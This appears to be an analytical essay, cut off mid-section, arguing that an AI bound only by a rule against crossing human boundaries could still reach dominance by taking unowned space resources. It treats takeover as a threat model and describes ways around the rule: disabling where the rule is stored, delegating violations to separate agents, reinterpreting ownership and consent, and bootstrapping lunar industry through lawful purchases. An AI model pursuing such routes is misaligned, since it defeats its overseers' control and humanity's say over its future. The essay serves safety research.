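# Unowned resources in space as a route to AI dominance that violates no human boundary

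## What a boundary constraint forbids and what it leaves open

A boundary constraint is a proposed safety rule for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It forbids an AI system from crossing, without consent, the boundaries that separate people and groups from the rest of the world, such as a person's skin, the walls of a home, the edge of a property or the border of a state. The rule has a modest aim. An AI that followed it might never make the world good, but it would not kill people, rob them or invade their countries, and people could take their time deciding everything else.

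The rule leaves nearly the whole universe, by volume, open to an AI. Asteroids, other stars and almost all of the Sun's light lie outside every human boundary, so an AI could take them without touching anyone or anything that anyone owns. It might then hold so much more matter and energy than humanity that people would survive only because it allowed them to, or would at least lose any say in what happens beyond Earth. Whether this could happen depends on a chain of claims about engineering and ethics, the first of which concerns the rule itself.

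### Cells, people and states

Take a bacterium. Its membrane keeps the chemistry inside apart from the chemistry outside, and if the membrane goes, so does the bacterium. A person has skin, and also something less visible: control over which information gets in and what to make of it. A state has a border, and it stops governing itself when a foreign army crosses and stays. Chris Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, uses these three cases to suggest that much of what "safety" means, for any agent, is that its membrane stays whole. ("Membrane" and "boundary" are two words for the same thing in this literature.)

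The idea draws most on Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of posts that Critch, an AI researcher, began in July 2022. The series aims to connect a concept missing from the foundations of game theory to the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Game theory describes players by what they want, but largely leaves out where a player ends and the rest of the world begins. Critch's examples of boundaries, which Lakin gathered in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, a fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall and a national border. Critch insists that these are more than social norms. Each marks a place where causal influence is weaker, so most of what happens on one side does not directly alter the other.

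In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch turns this into a definition: a boundary is an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables that screens an inside from an outside, so that someone who already knows the state of the layer learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Split the world into an interior *V*, an environment *E*, and a layer between them with a perceiving part *P* and an acting part *A*. If the layer screens perfectly, then

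Pr(next *V* | *V*, *P*, *A*, *E*) = Pr(next *V* | *V*, *P*, *A*).

The environment affects what the interior does next only through what the layer lets in. This condition is "approximate" because real membranes leak, and Lakin proposes measuring how badly something has pierced the layer by how much information leaks inward past it. Ordinary speech reaches a person through the ears and so doesn't pierce the layer, whereas a bullet does, because it changes the interior whether or not anyone perceives it.

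### Why anyone would want so thin a rule

That definition doesn't mention preferences, happiness or the good. Respecting a bacterium's boundary means leaving its membrane alone, which doesn't require finding out what bacteria want. This greatly appeals to people who have given up hope of writing human values into a machine.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, bases its safety plan on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis applies to an AI that plans inside a model of the world. It says that possible futures in that model have some set of features, each scored at zero or below, that people can understand and an AI could feasibly hold at zero. It also says that if all the scores stay near zero, humanity is very probably safe from extinction and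 comparable disasters. Boundary violations are davidad's leading candidate for these features. A future without violations scores zero, and worse violations score lower. Because no future can score above zero, the AI cannot raise its score by doing people favours, and nobody has to define what counts as a favour.

*«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (Lakin, 2023) compares the boundary constraint with two other goals for AI. The most ambitious is humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The least ambitious is "don't kill everyone". davidad is looking for a property strictly between the two, strong enough to guarantee the second and much easier to write down than the first. The earliest powerful systems would need only that property, and people could work on the rest once the period of acute danger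 had passed. davidad endorsed the post as a fair picture of his best hope.

A rule this minimal also leaves out things most people would like an AI to do. According to Lakin's compilation, davidad's plan would protect people against violence and pandemics but probably not against cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary. In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that protecting boundaries would not cover all of safety.

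D'Alessandro (2024) gives a more general reason for caution in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, arguing that an AI can follow moral rules without being safe for humans, and can be safe without following them. The paper's main targets are full moral theories, which might direct a machine to do something terrible. A bare boundary rule doesn't require the machine to do anything, so if it is dangerous, the danger must lie in what it permits.

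### Six acts

Call an AI boundary-respecting if, by assumption, it never crosses a human boundary without consent. Here are six things that it might consider doing.

| Act | May the AI do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a farm | No | The farm has an owner, who has not agreed |
| Poisoning a river | No, if the poison reaches bodies or property; otherwise unclear | The river itself may belong to nobody |
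| Buying a factory | Yes | The owner agrees to the sale |
| Mining an asteroid | Yes | Nobody lives there or holds title to it |
| Collecting sunlight that misses Earth | Yes | The light crosses nobody's body, land or territory |
| Settling another star | Yes | As far as anyone knows, nobody is there |

The river case is harder if nobody owns the river or drinks from it, and the poison only kills the fish that a village lives on. A commenter on Lakin's post about membranes asked davidad about a similar case, in which someone destroys all your food sources but never touches your body. davidad answered that this was almost surely not a violation. He concluded that a safety plan needs a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a hospitable atmosphere, alongside the prohibition.

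Buying the factory is allowed because crossing a boundary with consent is not a violation. In the dialogue with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to surgery. An AI that protected skin regardless of consent would stop the operation. But consent is a weak requirement. In his comment about the food sources, davidad also held that offering people a bad trade they will predictably accept is not a violation, provided that nobody has corrupted their judgement. He regarded superhuman persuasion as a weak point of the whole concept that would need extra rules. Withholding a cure from someone who is dying is not a violation either.

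Together, those verdicts permit a good deal of harm. One reader of Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that takes over the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed no boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft. That seems right, but it only helps if somebody got the AI to make that promise.

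The last three acts in the table raise fewer puzzles. Mining an asteroid crosses no one's bodily or property boundary. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest goes into empty space. A collector could capture that light without crossing a boundary, as long as it didn't shade Earth. These are unowned resources, meaning matter, energy and locations to which no person, company or state holds title. People may still badly want them, and may be worse off if someone else gets them first. Theories of just acquisition disagree about whether the first taker gains any right to them. Law can apply to them too, since space treaties restrict what states may claim.

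The world's governments could try to close the gap by declaring that humanity jointly owns the asteroids and the stars, which would make mining them without permission trespass. A comment on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad points out that property and sovereignty already vary with culture, local law and custom, so lines of this kind can move. But no living system maintains this particular line, and no Markov blanket encloses both humanity and the asteroid belt. Boundaries were appealing partly because an AI could find them in the structure of the world, and a decree about Alpha Centauri looks much more like the arbitrary norms from which Critch distinguished them. A safety rule could still include the decree, but then somebody would have to settle who owns the galaxy, and the rule was attractive because it let people put off questions like that.

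### The night-watchman and its resource clause

davidad had seen part of the problem by August 2022, in a series of tweets that Lakin's bare-bones post preserves. They propose a "night-watchman singleton". A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary, is a single agent at the top of the world with no rivals able to oppose it. The night-watchman state is the minimal state that Robert Nozick made famous, which protects people against violence and theft and does little else. davidad's watchman would secure a baseline of safety for its citizens. Everyone could then have an AI of their own, because the watchman would keep those AIs from going to war.

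The watchman's objective has two parts. It counts violations of citizens' boundaries, and it also counts how far citizens "fall short of baseline access to natural resources". One way to write it is

*U* = min over all citizens *i* of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), with *b*ᵢ ≤ 0 and *r*ᵢ ≤ 0.

Here *b*ᵢ is zero when nobody has violated citizen *i*'s boundary, and *r*ᵢ is zero when that citizen has at least the baseline. Because the formula takes a minimum, the score depends only on the worst-off citizen, so abundance elsewhere can't offset starvation in one village.

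This fixes the river case. The villagers without fish fall below the baseline, so *r*ᵢ turns negative for each of them and the watchman has reason to act. The same fix also covers an AI that lawfully buys all the farmland in a region and locks the gates, or one that dims the Sun.

It does not close the gap in space, at least on the natural reading. Since *r*ᵢ can never rise above zero, anything beyond the baseline does not affect the score. If an AI takes every asteroid and every reachable star but leaves Earth its air, its water and its one part in two billion of the sunlight, every citizen still has the baseline, and the outcome scores zero, the best possible score. This is true whether the AI is the watchman or a private AI that the watchman supervises.

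Much therefore depends on the baseline, which the tweet does not specify. In his 2022 plan, davidad described a floor of resources sufficient for at least everyone's previous standard of living, which is a floor on the scale of Earth. Raising it to an equal share of everything within reach would let the clause close the gap, but would require a theory of who is owed what. People not yet born are a further difficulty, because the minimum is taken over citizens and they may not count as citizens yet.

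davidad's 2022 plan also included other safeguards. The AI would optimise only over a limited period, perhaps some decades, to avoid locking in the future. A system with a thirty-year horizon would have little use for another star, though it might have plenty for the asteroid belt. davidad has since said that his later research programme, Safeguarded AI, makes the 2022 draft largely outdated. The objection about space resources applies much more to the boundary rule alone than to either of these designs as a whole.

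*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Eric Neyman, 2025) independently proposes a similar watchman, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with an explicit duty to prevent premature claims to space. Neyman asks the reader to imagine that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving up its share of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Neyman argues that nobody today should feel bound by it, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. By the same reasoning, if Singapore now bought a large part of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes. Neyman admits to having no worked-out account of how space would later open to claims.

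One commenter on Neyman's post thought the duty unnecessary because other powers would ignore such a claim, much as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly found lands between them. This is a fair point about claims that exist only on paper, but it applies much less to a claimant whose machines are already working at the site.

Another commenter noticed a deeper problem. When negotiations on Earth break down, the obvious fallback is that everyone keeps what they have and nobody goes to war. It is hard to name a similar fallback for unclaimed resources. A boundary rule works by preserving existing boundaries, and there are hardly any in space.

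### The argument, step by step

The objection to the boundary rule can now take the form of seven premises.

1. **The rule permits the taking.** Asteroids, most sunlight and other star systems lie outside all human boundaries, so a boundary-respecting AI may use them.
2. **The AI has a motive.** Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so an AI may seek them whatever it finally wants. (The name for this thesis is instrumental convergence.)
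3. **It can start lawfully from Earth.** It can get its first machines into space through purchase, agreement and permission.
4. **Its industry can grow.** Once there, the machines can build more machines from local material and sunlight.
5. **Its lead can last.** Competitors who start later, or grow more slowly, do not catch up.
6. **The lead gives power over people.** Wealth in space becomes leverage on Earth, and the AI can gain that leverage without breaking the rule.
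7. **Humanity loses its future.** People forfeit most of what they and their descendants could have done beyond Earth.

If the premises hold, an AI could keep the boundary rule perfectly and humanity would still not be safe.

Premise 6 uses Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. An agent that could dominate the world has this advantage even if it never does so.

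Premise 7 concerns the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, puts the endowment at 10^85 computational operations or more, enough to run about 10^58 human lives as software. Losing most of it would count as a catastrophe by the standard D'Alessandro adopts, which covers threats to humanity's potential as well as its survival.

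The first five premises together imply that the AI gains a lasting lead. Given that lead, either premise 6 or premise 7 is enough for a bad outcome. People might keep full control of Earth but lose the stars, in which case premise 7 would be true and premise 6 false. Or they might fall under the AI's power while caring little about distant galaxies. A critic who accepts the first five premises therefore has to refute both of the last two.

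The objection also doesn't have to be certain to succeed. davidad's hypothesis is that safety has a *high probability*, so the chain of premises only has to be likely enough to make that false. If premises 2 to 5 each have a made-up 80% chance of being true and are independent, the AI gets its lasting lead about 41% of the time, which is far too often to call the plan safe. If each has a 20% chance, the figure falls below 0.2% and the worry is far less pressing. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the real probabilities, which have to be estimated by examining each premise separately.

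Two replies can be made without waiting for that. One is that such an AI would not stop at unowned things, because a system that wanted whole stars would also want Earth and look for a way around the rule. The other is that space has so many resources that an AI could take an enormous share and still leave people more than they could ever use.

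## Why an AI that leaves people alone would still want the rest of the universe

A robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players would have a reason to acquire computing power and money, even if it had no interest in money or asteroids for their own sake. More computing power would let it search more moves, and money would buy computing power, books and tutors. The robot is a favourite example of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

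Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that an AI has a reason to explore space because most resources are there. It also has a reason to hurry, because whoever arrives first can use the resources for longer and keep others away from them. Omohundro lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways to get resources that somebody already holds. A boundary rule forbids the last three, and manipulation as well if it corrupts someone's judgement, but it allows the AI to trade and to take resources that nobody holds.

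Nick Bostrom named the thesis instrumental convergence. His version, as quoted in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), is that certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.

An AI could want more resources without being greedy or having any special urge to own things, because resources help with most goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, compares this to air travel. Nearly all passengers have bought tickets, because they wanted to go somewhere rather than because they enjoy buying tickets. The article also considers four machines with very different goals. One makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible, and one builds a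 happy civilisation among the stars. All four do better with more matter and energy. The article stresses that the claim has exceptions. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, however useful timber is.

### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the argument into mathematics. Their universe has *n* regions. At each step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, the agent picks an action there, and the state and the action together determine the next state. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there, and afterwards it gets some resources back, perhaps more than it put in and perhaps fewer. At the end it adds up how much it likes the final state of each region:

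*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

It follows whichever feasible plan makes this total largest.

"Resource" here means anything that makes new actions possible, including technologies as well as materials such as iron. Space travel fits this definition because an agent can't affect a distant region until it has obtained and used whatever the journey requires. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call space travel a convergent instrumental goal, because an agent that reaches more regions can either arrange them to its liking or use what it finds there.

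In the theorems, an agent is *indifferent* to a region if *U*ᵢ is constant, meaning that it does not care what state the region ends up in. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gives back everything it borrows at each step and, at least once, yields something extra. The intended example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no outside resources.

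*Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and one of its optimal plans leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch there, meaning a set of actions that takes resources from *i* and returns whatever it borrowed. Then some optimal plan takes resources from *i*. Adding the cheap lunch to the original plan changes nothing in the other regions, because the borrowed resources are returned. The agent does not care what happens in *i*, so the new plan has the same total utility and is also optimal.

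This is a weak result, since the agent might equally well leave the region alone. The next theorem removes that possibility.

*Theorem 2.* Let *u* be the highest total the agent can reach in the other regions without resources from *i*. If the agent is indifferent to *i*, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan *b* in the other regions with *U*(*b*) > *u*, then every optimal plan takes resources from *i*. Region *i* contributes the same constant, *c*, whatever state it ends in, so a plan that takes nothing from it scores at most *u* + *c*. The cheap lunch together with *b* scores *U*(*b*) + *c*, which is higher.

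Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about region *i*, but whose total utility can change by at most Δ*u*ᵢ depending on the region's state. If *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, every optimal plan still takes resources from *i*. Even if taking them turns the region from the best possible state into the worst, the agent loses at most Δ*u*ᵢ there and gains more than that elsewhere.

The mathematics is simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the result to look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro's argument. The proofs are useful mainly because they make the assumptions explicit. A critic has to deny that the agent maximises a total of this kind, that extra resources would help it, or that acquiring them would yield more resources than it uses.

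### Closing the human region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to show that a powerful agent indifferent to people would strip the region where people live of its resources. They did not consider an agent that cannot act in that region, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

We can model a strict boundary by removing every action in the human region, *h*, except doing nothing. The actual boundary rule is looser because it makes an exception for consent, so if this restriction fails to contain the agent, the actual rule will too. Theorem 2 still holds for any other region *i*, provided that the lunch in *i* and the plan it supplies with resources draw nothing from *h*. The proof needs no change because the model allows any list of actions in any region, including a list for *h* that contains only doing nothing. The agent cannot alter *h*, so *h* adds the same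 amount to its total utility whichever plan it follows elsewhere. Whether the agent loves people, hates them or is indifferent to them therefore doesn't affect which plan is best.

The Bit Universe is the paper's toy example of this. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. In each region, at each step, the agent may burn one bit, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent's score is the number of 1s, weighted by how much it values each region.

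Suppose an AI values only region *g*, which starts as 0000, and has no stored energy. Its only source of energy is *g* itself, so it burns two bits of *g* and uses the energy to set the other two to 1. Now add an unowned region *v* of four bits and a human region *h* that the AI may not touch.

| | Valued region *g* | Unowned region *v* | Human region *h* | 1s in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 0110 | 1011 | 0 |
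| Best result without *v* | XX11 | 0110 | 1011 | 2 |
| Best result with *v* | 1111 | XXXX | 1011 | 4 |

Without breaking the rule, the agent burns the whole unowned region *v*, one bit per step, and uses each unit in *g* a step later. After five steps it has fully achieved its goal. Any plan that spared even one bit of *v* would leave it with at most three 1s.

Each 1 in *g* takes a unit of energy to make and an unburnt bit to hold it. With *k* unowned bits, the agent can therefore get at most (4 + *k*)/2 1s in *g*, rounded down, up to a maximum of four. A fifth unowned bit wouldn't help this agent, because four are enough to fill *g*.

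The model unrealistically assumes that regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources, so burning *v* cannot dim the light in *h*. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, real physics has no such clean divisions, and a swarm of collectors near the Sun could shade Earth. An AI that respected boundaries would have to put its collectors somewhere less convenient, but it would still have reason to collect sunlight.

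### A price and a prohibition

If *v* has only two bits, an agent that keeps the rule can make only three 1s. It could make four if it also burned two bits of *h*.

Suppose the designers had given the agent a strong preference for leaving *h* intact, worth *p* points, instead of forbidding it to touch *h*. Each 1 in *g* is worth *w* points. By Theorem 3, the agent burns the human region whenever *w* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 5, people are safe when *w* is 1 but not when it is 10. The designers can raise *p*, but they have to raise it above every gain the agent will ever discover, including gains from technology nobody has yet imagined. A prohibition has no such threshold, which is a good reason to make the boundary a rule rather than a preference.

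But the prohibition has to be stored somewhere, and the agent may be able to reach it. In the model, a distant region stays closed until the agent acquires what it needs for the journey. Suppose *h* is locked in the same way and the key is in another region, such as the computer that holds the rule, where the agent can take it without using any resources. With the two-bit *v*, taking the key raises the agent's total from three to four, so by Theorem 2 every optimal plan includes taking it. This example, too, goes beyond the paper. The model treats a safety rule the same way it treats distance, as an obstacle between the agent and something useful.

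So there is good reason to doubt that an AI with a motive to take the asteroids would stop there. The same motive gives it a reason to weaken the rule that protects Earth. Arbital's article argues along similar lines against the idea that most agents would converge on respecting property. If a paperclip maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips by ignoring property, and far fewer by respecting it, then respecting property is not its best strategy, even though trading with people is better than doing nothing.

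### The nearest thing the rule allows

The AI might not need to break the rule, because it could look for a way around it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that ranks *X* as the best option. Its designers dislike *X* and add a penalty *P*, which they believe covers everything of that kind. The system then settles on *X*′, the most similar option that *P* fails to cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one. A reader of the post offered the real case of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for finding strategies in a naval wargame, which repeatedly found a nearby strategy after a rule change had blocked the old one.

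Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, that an AI that feels something like nausea at the thought of changing its own code might build other agents to run the changed code for it. An AI that must not cross human boundaries could similarly build a machine that counts as separate from itself and let that machine cross them. It could also try to change how the words in its rules are interpreted. A rule about property depends on who counts as an owner, which a government might be open to persuasion about, and a rule about consent depends on what counts as agreeing.

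Critch's definition of a boundary may offer some protection here, because a fact about causes and effects is harder to argue with than a list of forbidden acts. That helps with bodies, but much less with farms and mineral rights, whose boundaries depend on documents.

Mining the asteroids is a nearest unblocked strategy. If a boundary rule stops an AI from taking the matter and energy on Earth, the AI can take matter and energy from places that no boundary covers. It doesn't have to exploit the rule's wording to do this, and the people who wrote the rule might even approve.

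As a remedy, the vase post suggests giving the AI many specific prohibitions and having it work out what they have in common. A robot told not to break white, blue or red vases should conclude that it ought not to break any vases. Readers disagreed about how far this would work. One argued that neural networks tend to find simple general patterns before complicated exceptions, so they would learn about vases and not about colours. Another replied that the simplest pattern is sometimes wrong. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest theory of what earns a reward is that somebody presses the button.

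The worry that an AI may learn the wrong rule from examples applies strongly to space. From a thousand examples of forbidden trespass, an AI might infer "don't cross people's boundaries" or "don't take away what people could have become". Only the second rule would stop it from taking the asteroids, but the first is far simpler. That simplicity is what attracted people to boundaries.

None of this rescues the boundary rule, because people are worse off if the AI finds a way around it on Earth than if it had kept to the asteroids. But the objection does affect where safety researchers should put their effort. Adding a clause about space to a rule that the AI will not keep achieves very little, and a rule that it keeps only because it gains nothing by breaking it is least dependable once the AI has more power than people do.

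The incentive to break the rule also varies between agents. With four unowned bits, the agent that wanted four 1s had no use for the key to *h*. If it had a hundred-bit *g* to fill, the key would be useful until the unowned region reached a hundred bits. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, even plentiful resources elsewhere do not protect Earth if taking Earth's as well still yields more than it uses.

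### What would hold it back

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks theorems of this kind prove much less than people think. He separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines. One is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The other is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help most of us, but most of us would not rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we also care about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs a third, stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

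This is a serious objection to the claim that an AI would overthrow humanity, but a much weaker one to the claim that an AI would want the asteroids. The would-be bank robber holds back because people would lose their money, whereas nobody owns the asteroids. Someone who would never rob a bank will happily pick mushrooms in a wood that belongs to nobody, and may well take as many as they can carry. An AI could have a more demanding scruple, such as concern for people who might have wanted the asteroids in three hundred years, but that scruple would have to come from something other than the boundary rule.

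The same contrast weakens an argument from Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. In Thorstad's account, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options because it leaves fewer agents to deal with. Using up a lump of rock doesn't reduce the number of agents, so it wouldn't close options in this way.

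Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore the people who design the system. The designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe and could give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources *into* that region whenever it could. This objection is right, and it shows that a motive to take the asteroids is not sinister in itself, since a perfectly benevolent AI would also want them and would use them to benefit people. But designers who knew how to describe and weigh what is good for people would have little need of a boundary rule, which is meant for designers who don't know how to do this.

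Thorstad doubts that the danger would survive a few fairly simple technical repairs, such as moral side-constraints, limits on how much utility an agent can get, and aversion to risk. But the closed region *h* is already a side-constraint, and the agent still took *v*. Another proposal is for the AI to estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and then either multiply the act's value by γ or ignore any act for which γ is too low. Plenty of people would object to "take the reachable universe", so its γ would be low, but hardly anyone would object to "mine this asteroid". An AI that took asteroids one at a time might never meet an act that failed the test, so the test works only if the AI has to submit its whole plan at once.

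Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so, and that they give it no moral motivation. Thorstad allows that a real AI might turn out like this but says that someone has to argue for it, which seems fair. The argument about asteroids requires less, because the AI only has to think, as many decent people do, that taking what nobody owns is fine.

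### Agents that are easy to please

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to say exactly how much truth there is in the thesis. The paper uses decision trees instead of regions. In each tree, an agent makes choices, chance intervenes, and an outcome results. The wider the range of probability distributions over outcomes an agent can bring about from a position in the tree, the more power it has there. Tarsney then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals come from a lottery that favours no outcome over any other.

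If one position offers everything another does and more, this random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and may accept some risk to get there. Real choices are seldom like that, because taking one option usually means giving up another, but unowned resources come closer than most. An AI that controls an asteroid can always leave it idle, so it keeps nearly every option it had before. It loses only the resources it used to get there, and perhaps some goodwill.

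Beyond these cases, the thesis makes few predictions. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power fits every agent, using a pair of positions that different agents rank differently. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, over the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Without knowing which sort of agent it is, we can't predict which position it will regard as more powerful.

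The difference between these two agents matters a great deal for space. The easily pleased one mainly wants insurance against a few bad outcomes. Its preferences are often satiable, meaning that beyond some amount, extra resources do little or nothing to satisfy them. For example, davidad's night-watchman has no use for a galaxy in itself, because its score cannot rise above zero.

Such an AI might still use a galaxy for protection. Arbital's button-presser has only one small goal, but it would build fortresses around the button and store energy for repairs. Suppose an agent like this starts with a 1% chance of failure, and each doubling of its defences halves that chance. The first doubling cuts the risk by half a percentage point, and the tenth by about a thousandth of a point. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent keeps expanding if expansion has no drawbacks, but stops early if the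 drawbacks are more than slight.

A mixture of satiable and insatiable goals is more troublesome. Suppose nearly everything an AI cares about is satiable, but it also has a faint preference for more of something, such as knowledge or copies of a pattern it finds pleasing. On Earth, the satiable goals would govern almost everything it did. Once those goals were satisfied, distant stars could serve only the faint preference, and Theorem 2 requires only that the gain be greater than zero. Designers who rely on satiable preferences therefore have to make *all* of them satiable. Building an agent that accepts any result above some threshold is not enough either, because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, one sure way to clear the threshold is to build a second agent without one.

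Tarsney gives no reason to think that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random, and allows that they might predictably include a distaste for power. Developers might be able to instil that distaste. But an AI that dislikes having power over people could still be comfortable collecting sunlight. To be put off that too, it would have to dislike accumulation itself, which is unusual and which a boundary rule would not teach it.

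It is therefore easier to show that an AI would want unowned resources than that it would want power over people, though the motive still depends on how much effort and material it would take to get them. An insatiable agent would give up almost anything to reach the asteroids, but one that wanted them only for a little extra security might not think even one rocket worth building. Both would have to begin on Earth, where other people own the materials and launch sites and control the permits.

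## What the AI needs from Earth before it can expand

To reach an asteroid, an AI needs chips, machines, a rocket and a launch site, all of which people own. The Earth-bound phase is the period in which an AI's space industry still depends on goods, land, money or permission from people on Earth. The boundary rule constrains the AI most during this phase, because the AI may take only what the owners agree to part with.

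Courts do not treat an AI as a person who can own property or make contracts, so a human or a company has to do both for it. The most likely partner is the company that developed the AI, whose consent it needs anyway because it runs on that company's computers. Once it has a partner, the AI can honestly get what it needs from Earth in the same ways any business does.

| What the AI needs | Who has to agree | An honest way to get it |
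|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Chip makers, and governments that control exports | Purchase, with an export licence where the law requires one |
| Mining and manufacturing machines | Equipment makers and engineers | Purchase, employment or a development contract |
| Rockets | A launch company | A launch contract |
| A launch site | The landowner, and the state that licenses launches | A lease and a launch licence |
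| Energy | Power companies and fuel suppliers | A supply contract, until solar panels in space take over |
| Radio spectrum | A national regulator, which coordinates with other countries | A licence |
| Money | Customers, investors or the AI's owners | Paid work, or capital raised through a human-owned company |

An AI that does valuable work can earn the money it needs and buy most of the rest. But a government can refuse a licence no matter how much the AI offers to pay.

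One company can also hold several of these. SpaceX builds rockets, runs launch sites, operates thousands of satellites and develops AI, so an AI working for SpaceX would need far fewer outside approvals than the table suggests.

### How much has to leave Earth

In the summer of 1980, NASA sponsored a study of how to build a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), contains the results. The study's example was a 100-tonne seed factory, the smallest set of machines that can build more of itself from local material and energy. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, workshops held by the Space Studies Institute between 1978 and 1980 had already estimated the mass of partially self-replicating lunar factories at 15 to 107 tonnes.

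*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) describes a way to send much less, starting with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set has a mass of about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It would build a second generation out of poor lunar alloys, cruder than the first and two and a half times as heavy. Later generations would improve on it, working up towards present-day technology. The whole process needs 12 tonnes from Earth if manufacturing goes slowly and 41 tonnes if it runs at full speed. In the slow case, the equipment on the Moon levels off at around 100 tonnes before growing rapidly. That total is close to the 1980 figure, but most of the equipment is made from lunar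 material.

Electronics are the last thing the factory becomes able to make. The third generation would make 90% of its own electronics, the next two 95% and 99%, and only the sixth would make all of them. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass it needs from Earth grows exponentially along with it. Chips are therefore the best place for people to keep some control, and making them is harder than the plan's percentages suggest. One of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire 1980 factory. Metzger and colleagues would accept cruder chips at first.

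But electronics are also light, so an AI worried about losing its suppliers could order a large stockpile early. In the plan, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. At that ratio, 100 tonnes of electronics would be enough for nearly 2,000 tonnes of machines.

People would also have less control than they do in the plan by Metzger and colleagues. In that plan, workers on Earth steer the robots remotely, using a virtual copy of the site to cope with a delay of about 2.5 seconds. Those workers could go on strike, but an advanced AI could steer the robots itself, or run on computers at the site.

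All these masses come from a spreadsheet, and nobody has built anything like the factory it describes. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. If assembly took the robots three times as long as they assume, the landed mass would rise from 41 tonnes to about 83, unless the builders accepted another six to eight years of delay. A single generation could take as long as ten years at the printing speeds they found in commercial machines. An AI with no deadline might accept the delay, but people would have longer to change their minds.

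### What the launches would cost

Landing one tonne near the Moon's poles means launching about four tonnes to low Earth orbit, since most of the launched mass is fuel and equipment for the rest of the trip. If *m* is the landed mass in kilograms and *p* is the price of putting a kilogram into low orbit, then

launch cost ≈ 4 × *m* × *p*.

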